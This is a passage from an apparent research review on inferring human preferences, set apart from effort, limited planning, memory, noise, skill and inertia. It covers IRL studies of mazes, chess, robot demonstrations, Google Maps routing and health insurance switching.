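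The model also assumes that System 2's reward function is what the person truly wants. Peysakhovich states this openly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs an assumption of this kind. But the walks don't support it, since someone who thought the diet was the mistake could accept the same fitted model and give the person the donut.

### Stopping a search early

In a softmax model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the values of the options, not on how hard it is to work out which is best. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. When the route to the orange star is harder to work out but not longer, the agent goes to the blue one. A softmax model can't explain both choices with the same values.

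Their alternative starts from an algorithm that can stop at any moment and still give an answer. In a maze, it might search one step ahead, then two, then three, and choose the best move found so far. The learner treats the stopping point, which it doesn't observe, as a budget that can change from move to move but follows a pattern typical of the person or group being modeled.

To fit the model, the learner starts with a candidate reward function and computes how likely the observed move would be at each possible stopping point. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the stopping points it estimates the person uses more often. It then adjusts the rewards and the weights together to make the observed moves as likely as possible. The computation is manageable because a search that looks 20 steps ahead has already completed every shallower search.

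Suppose café B's coffee is worth 2 more than café A's and the walks are equally long, but B is hidden among alleys. On days when a person works out the route, they choose B 88% of the time, and on other days they go to A. If they work it out half the time, they go to B on 44% of days. A softmax learner would infer that A's coffee is slightly better. A learner that also infers the person's planning budget, meaning how often they work out the route, can't recover the difference in value from this record either, because 44% also fits a difference of 3 and a person who works out the route 46% of the time. It also requires choices the same person made where both cafés were in plain view. They would choose B 88% of the time there, which gives the difference in value, and the 44% in the alleys then gives the budget.

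Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated walks through mazes, people's descriptions of colours and human chess games. In the mazes, agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead headed for exits of different value. In each of the colour game's 46,994 rounds, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. A literal speaker calls a purple patch "purple", but a speaker who thinks about the listener may call it "blue" if another patch is a better purple. The budget was the number of iterations of this reasoning in the colour game and the number of positions the player examined in chess.

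| Task | Correct predictions by the rival model | Correct predictions by the budget model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mazes | 20% | 44% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Chess, games grouped by time allowed | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The baseline was a softmax model in the mazes and the colour game. In chess, it was a search model with a fitted parameter for how much players relied on search rather than habitual moves. The budget model's large advantage in the mazes almost vanished with human data, and in one comparison it did slightly worse than the baseline.

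The inferred budgets are more impressive than these scores. The weakest pairs in the colour game behaved like purely literal speakers, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the inferred search was longer for higher-rated players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. A designer could use a measure like this to recognise hurried choices.

These results provide less evidence about values. In chess, Jacob and colleagues first used about 6 million moves to learn what positions were worth, then fitted only the budgets to another 75,000 moves. Chess players also want to win, so there was little to discover about their goals. The budgets tracked skill when the goal was known, which leaves open whether a learner can infer both the budget and the goal.

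In the mazes, the learner did have to infer both. It recovered the five search depths almost perfectly, while softmax showed no real difference between the agents. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining wrong predictions came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. Some must have come from the randomness built into the agents' moves, but if they are even partly right, the learner misjudged the rewards despite inferring the limits correctly. This happened under ideal conditions, with agents that followed the learner's own model exactly.

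### A poor memory

People also act on memories that may be incomplete. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated a user in a T-shaped maze who sees an object in a room at the bottom and must then walk to the matching object at the top. At each step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each stored sighting.

With a perfect memory, the user looks once and goes straight to the correct arm of the maze. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the user looks for longer before setting off. At 70%, the user sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check, and at 100% the user guesses without looking. A learner that assumed perfect memory might conclude from the return trips that the user liked the bottom room.

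Zhu and colleagues' learner estimated the forgetting rate from the user's movements. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also trained an assistant that could stay silent, remind the user of what they had seen, or tell them where to go. Reminders carried a small penalty and instructions a larger one. The assistant rarely interrupted users with a forgetting rate of 0.3 or less. It gave more reminders to moderately forgetful users, and it relied more on direct instructions at rates of 0.9 and above, where users would soon forget a reminder.

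For an assistant, this is a better response than copying the user's route or assuming that the user enjoyed the detour. But Zhu and colleagues gave the learner the user's goal, the layout of the maze and the correct type of memory loss, so it had to infer only one number. All the users were simulated. If a real person kept reopening the same document, a learner would have to infer whether the person had forgotten what it said, wanted to check it or liked reading it.

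### Planning depth that changes with the situation

A person may plan far ahead on an empty road but only a moment ahead when a car is coming. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a learner that allows for such changes in planning depth. It learns one reward function for everything a player does and trains a separate simulated player for each of four planning depths. It then estimates how much weight each depth should get in each situation.

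The learner was tested on two real-time computer games. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across a road within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The learner had to predict moves on maps and in traffic that it had not trained on.

| Model | Road crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of depths fixed within each game | 61.7% | 67.5% |
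| Mix of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting depth vary clearly improved predictions, even compared with a model of the same size that fixed the mix of depths for a whole game. But direct imitation, which only copies what people tend to do in each situation, predicted best. It doesn't represent what anyone values, so accuracy on this test can't show that a model has separated values from limits.

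The new learner's rewards correlated with the standard learner's at about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the overtaking game. Two training runs of the same method agreed only a little better in the crossing game (0.80 to 0.85) and about equally well in the overtaking game. Allowing for limited foresight therefore changed the learned rewards very little, though it improved predictions by 9 or 10 percentage points. The standard learner may already have had the rewards roughly right, or both learners may have made the same mistakes.

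In the crossing game, people stood still more often than they stepped forward in 6 of the 10 kinds of situation that Kim, Jeong and colleagues examined, but both learned reward functions favoured stepping forward in all 10. Both correctly represented people as wanting to cross and waiting because of the traffic, rather than as enjoying the wait. The standard learner did this without modelling limited foresight.

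The inferred depths are also less well established than the chess budgets. In the overtaking game, the estimate of how much a player's planning depth changed near another car agreed poorly between training runs (0.17 to 0.28). Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose putting people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth changes. Checking whether the inferred reward stays the same would be just as useful, since the players would presumably still want to get across the road.

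### Accurate for the wrong reason

Predictive accuracy is an especially poor guide to values when the effort comes long before the reward. Suppose someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99 of those days. Another learner infers the goal correctly but is slightly wrong about when the person takes breaks, so it gets three days wrong. A designer who compared only the learners' accuracy would choose the first, and an assistant built on it would find the person more boring work.

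Offering the person the goal without the work, as the ride does in the three-state example, would distinguish the two explanations. A random sample of ordinary days will contain few such cases, so a designer has to look for them or create them.

### When everyone falls short

The methods described so far need a model of why people make mistakes. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

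This helps when people have different gaps in their knowledge. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues built a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts and simulated demonstrators who each knew only one shortcut. They used each learned reward function to score the truly best route, then measured how far that score fell below the highest score any route could get. A gap of 0 means that no route scores higher than the truly best one. This measure tests the learned values directly instead of the predictions.

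| Demonstrators | Error of a standard softmax-based learner | Error of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.564 | 0.389 |
| 20, each knowing a different shortcut | 0.550 | 0.043 |

The standard learner hardly improved because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often. Nineteen of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given shortcut, so the learner gave walking past it a higher reward than taking it. The new method could learn from the one demonstrator who took it.

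They found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made errors with the other four. Under the new method, the model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Under the standard method, it averaged 32%, worse than guessing, because it had learned to reward the common errors.

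The method handles demonstrators' ignorance better than reluctance they all share, because if every demonstrator avoids the same option as too tiring, none of them provides the missing evidence about it. The method also depends on the stated limits, which Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance.

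In the original café example, B's coffee was worth 2 more than A's, but the person mostly went to A because it was closer. Suppose a learner has to infer a reward function for the coffee alone, and someone sets it to assume that going to A falls short of the best choice by at most 1. It will then discard every reward function in which B's coffee is more than 1 better, including the true one. A limit of 2 would keep the true one, along with many in which A's coffee is better. To set the limit well, someone would already need to know how much the walk affects the person's choice.

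## Movement and robot studies on physical effort and limited skill

Physical effort is easier to measure than mental effort. Scientists know roughly how heavy an arm is and how its joints turn, and they can ask someone to make the same reach repeatedly. They can then estimate from the recorded movements how much accuracy the person gives up to save effort. Robot researchers face a related problem when people teach a machine through awkward controls, because the demonstrations reflect what people could manage as well as what they wanted.

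### The cost of a reach

Inverse optimal control infers from recorded movements which costs a person was trying to keep low. It is a form of IRL for bodies and machines that move continuously, with costs to minimise in place of rewards to maximise. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, used this cost for moving a hand to a target:

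cost = (final distance from target)² + (v × final speed)² + (f × final force)² + r × (average squared muscle command)

The weight v is how much the person minds the hand still moving at the end, and f is how much they mind it still pushing. The weight r is how much they mind effort along the way, so effort is the only path cost of the three. The distance term needs no weight because the other weights are relative to it.

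People also have noisy muscles, and the noise grows with the strength of the command. Someone who moves gently may therefore be saving effort or trying to stay accurate. Suppose a person makes a single push towards a target 10 cm away. A command of strength u moves the hand u cm on average, with a random error whose standard deviation is s × u. The expected cost is then

(10 − u)² + s²u² + ru²

and the best command is u = 10/(1 + s² + r). Noise and effort both shorten the push, and only the sum of s² and r affects how far the hand goes on average.

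| Person | s | r | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hand, dislikes effort | 0 | 0.25 | 8 cm | 0 cm |
| Some of each | 0.3 | 0.16 | 8 cm | 2.4 cm |
| Unsteady hand, doesn't mind effort | 0.5 | 0 | 8 cm | 4 cm |

A learner that ignores the noise will set r at 0.25 for all three people. It would then offer the third person a motor to do the pushing, although they need something to steady their hand. The learner can tell the three apart from repeated pushes, because the spread of the end points gives s.

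### Errors from ignoring noise

A real reach takes many steps, and the person corrects it using senses that are also noisy. Schultheis and colleagues' method starts with a guess at the weights, works out the best way to move given those weights and that noise, and calculates how probable the recorded movements would then be. It then adjusts the weights to make those movements as probable as possible. The person acts on a belief about where their hand is, which the researcher can't observe, so the method also keeps a running estimate of that belief.

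On simulated reaches with known weights, the average error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. A version that left out the noise that grows with the command had an error of 1.766. If these are natural logarithms, the first error is about 3% and the second is a factor of nearly 6. Even when the researchers gave the simpler version the correct average amount of noise, which nobody would know for a real person, its error was 0.702, or a factor of 2.

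When the method had only the hand's position to work from, the error for effort stayed small (0.04), but the errors for final speed and force rose to 0.11 and 0.26. Movements simulated with these less accurate weights still looked much like the originals, so even a simple reach leaves some ambiguity about the weights. Schultheis and colleagues' only real recordings came from a rhesus monkey. The fitted model reproduced its movements convincingly, but nobody knew the monkey's true weights.

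In *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) extended the method to more complicated movements, such as those of a two-jointed arm. Their method estimates four numbers: the cost of effort, the cost of still moving at the end, the noise in the muscles and the noise in the senses. They compared it with a softmax-based learner that does not represent a person's uncertainty about what they see. In each task, they simulated people with 100 different combinations of the four numbers.

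| Simulated task | Typical error of the new method | Typical error of the softmax-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging a pendulum upright | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

The softmax-based learner was especially bad at estimating noise, so these figures, which cover all four numbers, probably exaggerate how badly it estimates effort.

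Another of their simulations shows that a learner can mistake a search for information for a preference. A simulated person has to reach a target in a dim room with a light on one side. The person first moves away from the target, towards the light, where they can judge their position better. The softmax-based learner recovered the target but inferred that the person liked being on the bright side of the room. The new method correctly inferred poor vision and no liking for the light. However, when Straub and colleagues repeated the test with 100 combinations of vision, target and liking for light, the two methods estimated the liking about equally well, so the softmax-based learner doesn't always make this mistake. It still failed to estimate the person's vision, but it located the target more reliably.

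### Measurements on people

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, applied an earlier version of these methods to recordings of three people using a mouse to follow a blurry blob that moved at random around a screen. The cursor may lag behind because the person doesn't see the blob clearly, avoids large movements, has an unsteady hand, or expects the blob to move differently. The full model estimates all four influences, whereas the usual model attributes all of the lag to poor vision.

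The same people had taken a standard vision test with the same blobs, so the researchers could check the model's estimate of visual uncertainty, one of its four estimates. For all but the faintest blob, the full model's estimate averaged 2.39 times the test's figure, compared with 3.46 times for the vision-only model. (Straub and Rothkopf first published these ratios as 1.20 and 1.73, but *Correction* (2024) explains that their code had multiplied by √2 instead of dividing.) Allowing for effort, unsteadiness and mistaken expectations therefore reduced the discrepancy, but a large part remained. For the faintest blob, the ratios were 4.40 and 5.87. The researchers suggest, as one possible explanation, that people gave up following a blob they could still see. That would mean the cost of effort varied, whereas the model assumed it was constant.

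The full model also predicted the recordings far better. Its estimates suggest that two of the three people expected the blob to keep drifting in one direction, although the blob had no such tendency. But the study did not separately test how much each person disliked moving the mouse, so the effort estimates have less support than the vision estimates.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which kinds of effort people avoid. They used recordings of 15 people who each reached for a bar 20 times from each of five starting postures. The researchers considered seven possible costs, including energy, joint torque and joint acceleration, and let their weights change during the reach. Joint acceleration mattered most, especially at the beginning and end of the reach.

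A model with a single set of changing weights for everyone predicted the movements better than an older model with fixed weights for each person. Mehrdad and colleagues report a 27% improvement, but their figures for the five postures average 12.5 degrees of error against 15.7 for the older model, a 20% improvement. People may therefore differ less in how they weigh the physical costs of a simple reach than in how much they avoid mental effort. But the weights could change every two time steps, so the model could fit the movements well without describing what people care about. The model also assumed that the hand would end at the bar, so the weights show how people prefer to reach, not how much effort the bar was worth to them.

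### The spilled coffee

A person who teaches a robot may be unable to show it what they want. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are so difficult for them that their best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes they could have made any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

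The robot's conclusion depends on the person's choice set, here the movements they could have made with the joystick. For a given reward function, the softmax formula with more than two options is

P(demonstration) = exp(β × its reward) / Σ exp(β × reward of each movement in the choice set)

where β is 1 divided by the temperature. The robot has to guess the choice set, and its guess determines the sum in the denominator.

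Suppose a movement can spill 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the coffee. The robot considers two reward functions. One gives 1 point for every quarter of the coffee kept in the cup, and the other gives 1 point for every quarter spilled. The robot initially treats them as equally likely, with β at 1. The person can only make movements that spill 75% or 100%, and every demonstration spills 75%.

| Movements the robot thinks were possible | Probability that the person wants the coffee kept in, after one demonstration | After three demonstrations |
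|---|---|---|
| All five | 12% | 0.2% |
| 75% and 100% (the truth here) | 73% | 95% |
| 75% only | 50% | 50% |

More demonstrations make the first robot more confident in the wrong answer, while the third robot learns nothing.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that this pattern is general if the person always makes the best movement available to them. The robot then keeps a reward function only if no movement in its assumed choice set scores higher than the demonstration. If that set includes movements the person could not make, one of them may score higher under the person's true reward function, and the robot will wrongly reject that function. If the set leaves out movements the person could make, the demonstration is still the best of those that remain, so the robot keeps the true reward function, possibly along with many false ones. At worst, assuming too many options makes the robot certain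 of the wrong reward, while assuming too few means it learns nothing. Assuming too few is safer as long as the robot asks or waits when it is unsure.

The robot can't just wait for the person to show their full choice set, because people avoid bad movements when they teach. With β at 5 and only two possible movements, tilting the cup or flipping it over, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot therefore generates clumsier or lazier versions of each demonstration, with random deviations, fewer commands or fewer changes of command. If these versions would have spilled more coffee, the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the coffee in the cup.

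They tested this with 10 students, who used a joystick with two directions of movement to control an arm with seven joints. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and the researchers made every task impossible to demonstrate properly. For example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. A standard learner copied the students' mistakes, while the new method estimated the intended reward more accurately and produced nearly ideal movements. It also did better than a method that generated only random deviations, and the students rated it higher than both (p < 0.01). The students' average age was 22 and the researchers deliberately made the tasks difficult for them, so the study is only indirect evidence about the disabled and elderly users the method is meant to help.

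With this method, the robot can also mistake indifference for lack of skill. Someone who could have held the cup level may let it tilt because they don't mind a few drops on the table. Their demonstration would probably still spill less than the clumsier versions, so the robot would infer that they wanted the cup level. This mistake matters little to the person if the robot can easily keep the cup level, but it matters more if doing so slows the robot down.

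### Wrong beliefs about the controls

People can also fail because they misunderstand the controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person acts sensibly given their own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how the controls work. They first infer those beliefs from the person's actions in pursuit of known goals. They can then use the inferred beliefs to infer unknown goals.

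The first stage needs several known goals. With only one, the method could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expected every action to lead straight to that goal. In a simulated grid, a standard learner that assumed people understood the controls failed to recover their rewards, while a learner that first estimated their beliefs succeeded. A third learner, which tried to infer beliefs and rewards together, did much worse than the second. Reddy and colleagues relate this to Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

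They then asked 12 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a game about firing thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People played as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the version of physics that best explained their actions ran more slowly than the real game. The researchers used this version to build an assistant. For each key press, the assistant worked out where the player seemed to expect the craft to go and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With its help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. The players also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7.

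| Statement | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

The players knew what they were supposed to do even when they kept crashing, so a learner that inferred their goal from the crashes would have been badly wrong. They also took 84 actions a minute with the assistant and 18 without it, and a learner would have been wrong to treat the lower rate as a sign of little interest in the game.

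It is less certain that the method inferred people's beliefs correctly. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help anyone land, and the study did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the craft.

### Why daily life is harder

These researchers had three kinds of information that an ordinary assistant lacks. The first was the physics, which let them calculate how much force a movement took or what a thruster would do, whereas nobody has equations for the effort of comparing insurance policies.

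The researchers also knew the target, because they had chosen it and people had agreed to aim for it. When someone stops 2 cm short of a target they were asked to hit, the main explanations are effort and noise. But someone who abandons an online form halfway through may also have decided they didn't want what it was for. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work without known goals, but that not knowing the goals usually makes the person's beliefs too difficult to learn.

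Finally, people repeated the same movement many times, which let researchers separate a steady tendency from random error. Mehrdad and colleagues had 1,500 reaches to work with, while most people choose a mortgage only a few times. The review *Computational elements of natural vision* recommends experiments that are closer to everyday behaviour, with long sequences of actions and uncertain results instead of short, separate trials. Such experiments would test whether these methods still work when the person's situation keeps changing.

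### Unskilled and tired operators

Robot makers increasingly rely on demonstrations from people with little training. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a movement in eight demonstrations. The robots' performance improved by 89% on that movement and by 70% on movements the novices had not practised teaching. The novices presumably wanted the same movements before and after the guidance, so lack of skill caused much of what was wrong with their earlier demonstrations.

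Even skilled people look clumsy when the controls are poor. A joystick may move a robot arm in only a few directions at a time, so the operator has to keep switching between modes. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) had their robot ignore the operator's actions and learn only how close each situation was to the goal. The robot could then look for faster routes. On a real arm, it moved an object into place in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that copied the operator. The method assumes that the operator reached the right goal and took a slow route only because of the controls. If the operator had taken a longer route to keep a cup away from a laptop, the robot might remove the detour.

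A very poor demonstration can still identify the goal. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a learner trained on examples of behaviour with known rewards inferred where an object should go from gestures that never moved it. It scored 0.82 for getting the object close to the goal, compared with 0.90 for a robot given the true reward and zero or less for methods that copied the gestures. It performed better on consistently wrong behaviour than on very random behaviour. This fits the theory, since a learner can correct for a consistent mistake if different goals still lead to different behaviour.

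A robot can also ask people for more demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, assume that people keep a feature of the task steady across demonstrations if they care about it and have shown it properly. Their robot looks for features that vary widely, explains what it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address it. In simulations and a study with a real arm, this recovered people's rewards better than random requests did. But the joystick in Jonnavittula and Losey's study could tilt the cup in much the same way every time, and a robot might mistake that steady tilt for a preference and never ask about it.

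*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that an operator may respond consistently to something on their screen that the robot's sensors don't record. The demonstrations then look inconsistent to the learner, which may wrongly attribute the differences to randomness or changing preferences.

These studies compare levels of skill, training and kinds of control, but they provide little evidence about tiredness. Tiredness could affect how often operators take over from a robot, which is a common measure of progress. In *I3L* (2026), three operators of differing experience supervised a robot that was learning to hang up mugs, over three rounds of 25 attempts each. The share of the work in which they intervened fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one operator, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. The robot probably improved, but operators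 tired of correcting it would also have intervened less. Asking the same operators to supervise an unchanged robot when rested and when tired would show how much of such a fall comes from tiredness.

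## Field data on routes and health insurance

Companies and governments hold records of millions of choices that people made for their own reasons, with no researcher setting the goal or measuring the effort. Route records are easier to interpret because drivers tell a navigation app where they are going. Health insurance records are much harder to interpret because someone who keeps the same plan for years may like it, may dread the trouble of changing, or may never have looked at the alternatives.

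### Driving to a known destination

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied IRL to a road network with about 200 million states. Every stretch of road had a reward of zero or less, which amounts to a cost, and the destination had a fixed reward of zero and ended the trip. The learner therefore inferred only path costs, with no terminal preference, and could use the same road costs for every destination.

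It learned from 110 million trips that people navigated with the app. For each trip, the learner uses its current estimate of each road's penalty to predict how a driver would get to the destination. It models the next few steps as softmax choices and the rest of the trip as the lowest-penalty route, which is much quicker to compute. It then lowers the penalty for roads that drivers used more than predicted and raises it for roads they used less. Using softmax for ten steps gave the best routes and made training 70% faster than using it for the whole trip.

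The baseline was an existing system that added hand-set penalties, for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads, to the predicted travel time. The measure was the route match rate, which *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) defines as the percentage of recorded trips that exactly match the suggested route.

| Trips | Fastest route | Existing system | Learned costs |
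|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters, test cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The relative gains over the existing system were 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and scooters. Half of the drives still didn't exactly match the route suggested by the learned costs, though many of the misses must have been close, since suggested and actual routes overlapped by 72% on average.

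Most of the model's 360 million parameters are specific to one stretch of road. In the test cities, a model that used only general features, such as speed limit and surface, raised the match rate for driving from 42.7% to 46.3%. Adding the road-specific parameters raised it to 50.3%. So about half of the improvement came from learning about particular roads, which provides little evidence about what drivers want in general.

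Barnes gives an example from Nottingham. A road had a large gate, so the map listed it as private property and the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through it, so the learner gave that stretch a large positive adjustment. The adjustment corrects a mistake in the map and does not reflect a preference for gates. If someone started locking the gate, the app would keep sending drivers there until new trips or a corrected map changed the adjustment.

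### What the match rate rewards

A high match rate shows that the app suggests what drivers already do, whether from preference, habit or not knowing a better road. Suppose a back road saves 5 minutes, and each minute saved adds 0.4 to a route's utility in a softmax choice model. Drivers who know both roads then take the back road 88% of the time. If only 30% of drivers know it, 26% of all trips use it. A learner that assumes everyone knows both roads will conclude that something about the back road is as unpleasant as seven and a half extra minutes of driving.

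An app that suggested the main road would then match 74% of trips, and one that suggested the back road would match 26%, even though most drivers would prefer the back road once they knew about it. The real trips may also reflect the app's own suggestions, because people made them with navigation switched on and some were presumably following its directions. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops and other signs of poor quality, but they acknowledge that the system will still learn some rewards that are not people's true preferences. Telling a random group of drivers about the back road and tracking how many kept using it would show how much of the apparent dislike was ignorance.

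Potential shaping also leaves some road costs undetermined. If every road into a town cost 3 more and every road out of it cost 3 less, drivers would take the same roads as before. This ambiguity doesn't affect route advice, but it would mislead a planner who used the road costs to predict how many people would stop visiting the town if driving there became harder.

### Reasons to keep a plan

With health insurance, the learner has to infer both what people value and what holds them back. A service that automatically moved people to a cheaper plan would save money for those who had stayed on their old plan only because they disliked the paperwork, but others might lose access to their doctor.

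If premiums and tastes stayed the same, the order of people's choices could separate a liking for a plan from the trouble of switching. Suppose two people start in plan A. Over the next three years, one chooses A, B and B, and the other chooses B, A and B. Both spend one year in A and two in B, and both end in B. If switching took no effort, a person would be equally likely to follow either path, however much they preferred one plan. If each switch lowers utility by 1 on the softmax scale, the first path, with one switch, is 7.4 times as likely as the second, with three. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) shows that, under mild conditions, choices can reveal switching costs even when people plan ahead, whatever their lasting tastes. In real insurance markets, premiums change nearly every year, so researchers have had to find other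 comparisons.

### A year without a default

Handel (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, studied an American firm with about 9,000 employees. One year the firm replaced its range of health plans and required everyone to choose again with no default, so no plan had the advantage of being easier to choose. In later years, employees who did nothing stayed in the plan they had. Handel therefore had data on the same people choosing with and without a default.

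Handel focused on three of the new plans, which covered the same treatments by the same doctors. They differed mainly in their premiums and in how much of a medical bill the employee had to pay, so employees had little other reason to prefer one over another. A year after the forced choice, the premiums changed sharply. For the best-paid families, the premium for the most generous plan rose by $420 and the premium for the middle plan fell by $1,560.

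New employees had no default plan, so Handel compared them with people who had joined a year earlier. Each group had slightly more than 1,000 people, and the two were very similar in age, income and medical spending.

| Group | Chose the most generous plan | Chose the middle plan |
|---|---|---|
| Joined before the premiums changed, first choice | 21% | 23% |
| The same people, after the change | 20% | 26% |
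| Joined after the change, first choice | 11% | 43% |

In the year after the change, both groups could choose from the same plans at the same prices. The groups were so similar that different tastes are unlikely to explain the gap between 26% and 43%.

In a second test, preferences are an even less plausible explanation for employees' choices. The new premiums made the most generous plan a worse deal than the middle plan for 559 employees enrolled in it, whatever their medical bills. Only 61 of them (11%) left it that year, and staying cost these employees at least $374 on average. A year later, 75% of those still at the firm had not switched plans.

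To estimate the size of the inertia, Handel predicted each family's medical bills from its past claims. He assumed that families compared plans by the money they would have left after premiums and bills, allowing for a dislike of risk, and added a bonus for the plan they already had. For the 2,023 employees in the main analysis, the average bonus that best explained their choices was $2,032, with a standard deviation of $446. An employee with the average bonus would keep their current plan unless another seemed at least $2,032 better.

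The comparison with new employees is strong evidence that inertia exists, but the dollar figure depends on the model. The average ranged only from $1,886 to $2,087 under variations in the model's assumptions, but every version assumed that families knew roughly what their bills would be and understood the plans. If people hadn't noticed the new prices, a little trouble could have kept them from a large saving, and the model's estimate of the cost would still be large.

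Handel (2013) replaced "switching costs" with "inertia" in the title when publishing the study as *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*. The broader word suits an estimate that combines paperwork, habit and inattention. Handel found a sign that inattention was not the whole explanation. Families had about three times as much money at stake as single employees, so if inattention alone kept people in their plans, the estimate for families should have been about three times as high, but it was 1.4 times as high ($2,480 compared with $1,729).

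### When switching becomes easier for everyone

Handel also simulated a policy that cut inertia by three quarters, for example by giving employees better information. With premiums held fixed, people chose better plans and the average gain was worth 5.2% of the premiums they paid. When premiums depended on each plan's medical costs, as they did at the firm, the average employee lost 7.7%, or $115 a year.

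The loss came from adverse selection, in which the people with the highest expected bills gather in the most generous plan. When switching was easier, healthier people left that plan. Its average cost per member rose, which raised its premium and led more people to leave. After six simulated years the plan had 385 members, compared with 744 under full inertia. Employees who changed plans because of the policy gained $186 a year on average, while the others lost $442.

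These figures are based on the assumption that inertia is a mistake that harms people only through the plan they end up in. If inertia instead reflects only the real trouble of switching, the policy also reduces that trouble, and the average loss shrinks to $13 a year. Choice data can't determine which calculation is right.

*Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Saltzman, Swanson and Polsky, 2021) found that ending inertia in California's insurance exchange would also worsen adverse selection but would leave people better off by $902 a year each. Four insurers dominate that market, and they can charge more because customers rarely leave. Without inertia, average premiums would fall by 13.2%, or $58 a month according to NBER's *Buyer Inertia and the Cost of Health Insurance* (2021). Unlike Handel's firm, California also has a system for managing the selection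 of sicker people into some plans. An assistant can ignore these effects when it helps one person switch, but helping millions switch would change the prices they all face.

### Lasting tastes

Unlike the plans at Handel's firm, most health plans don't share the same doctors, which gives people a good reason to stay with the plan they have. *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2021, revised 2025) studies a subsidised insurance scheme for people on low incomes in Massachusetts. Five insurers each offered one plan. The law required the plans to offer the same benefits, but their hospitals and doctors differed.

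Researchers usually include everything they know about a person in the model and count any remaining tendency to stay with the same plan as a switching cost. In the Massachusetts data, a model with only premiums and a switching cost estimated that cost at $1,382 a year. Adding age, sex, region and illness lowered the estimate to $1,018, and adding the hospitals people had used before lowered it to $987. Part of the original estimate was evidently taste, and researchers can't be sure they have included every reason someone likes a plan.

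Pakes and colleagues instead let each person have a lasting taste of any size for each plan, and looked for comparisons in which those tastes cancel out. They used moment inequalities, which are limits on how often people should make certain choices if the switching cost is above or below a given amount.

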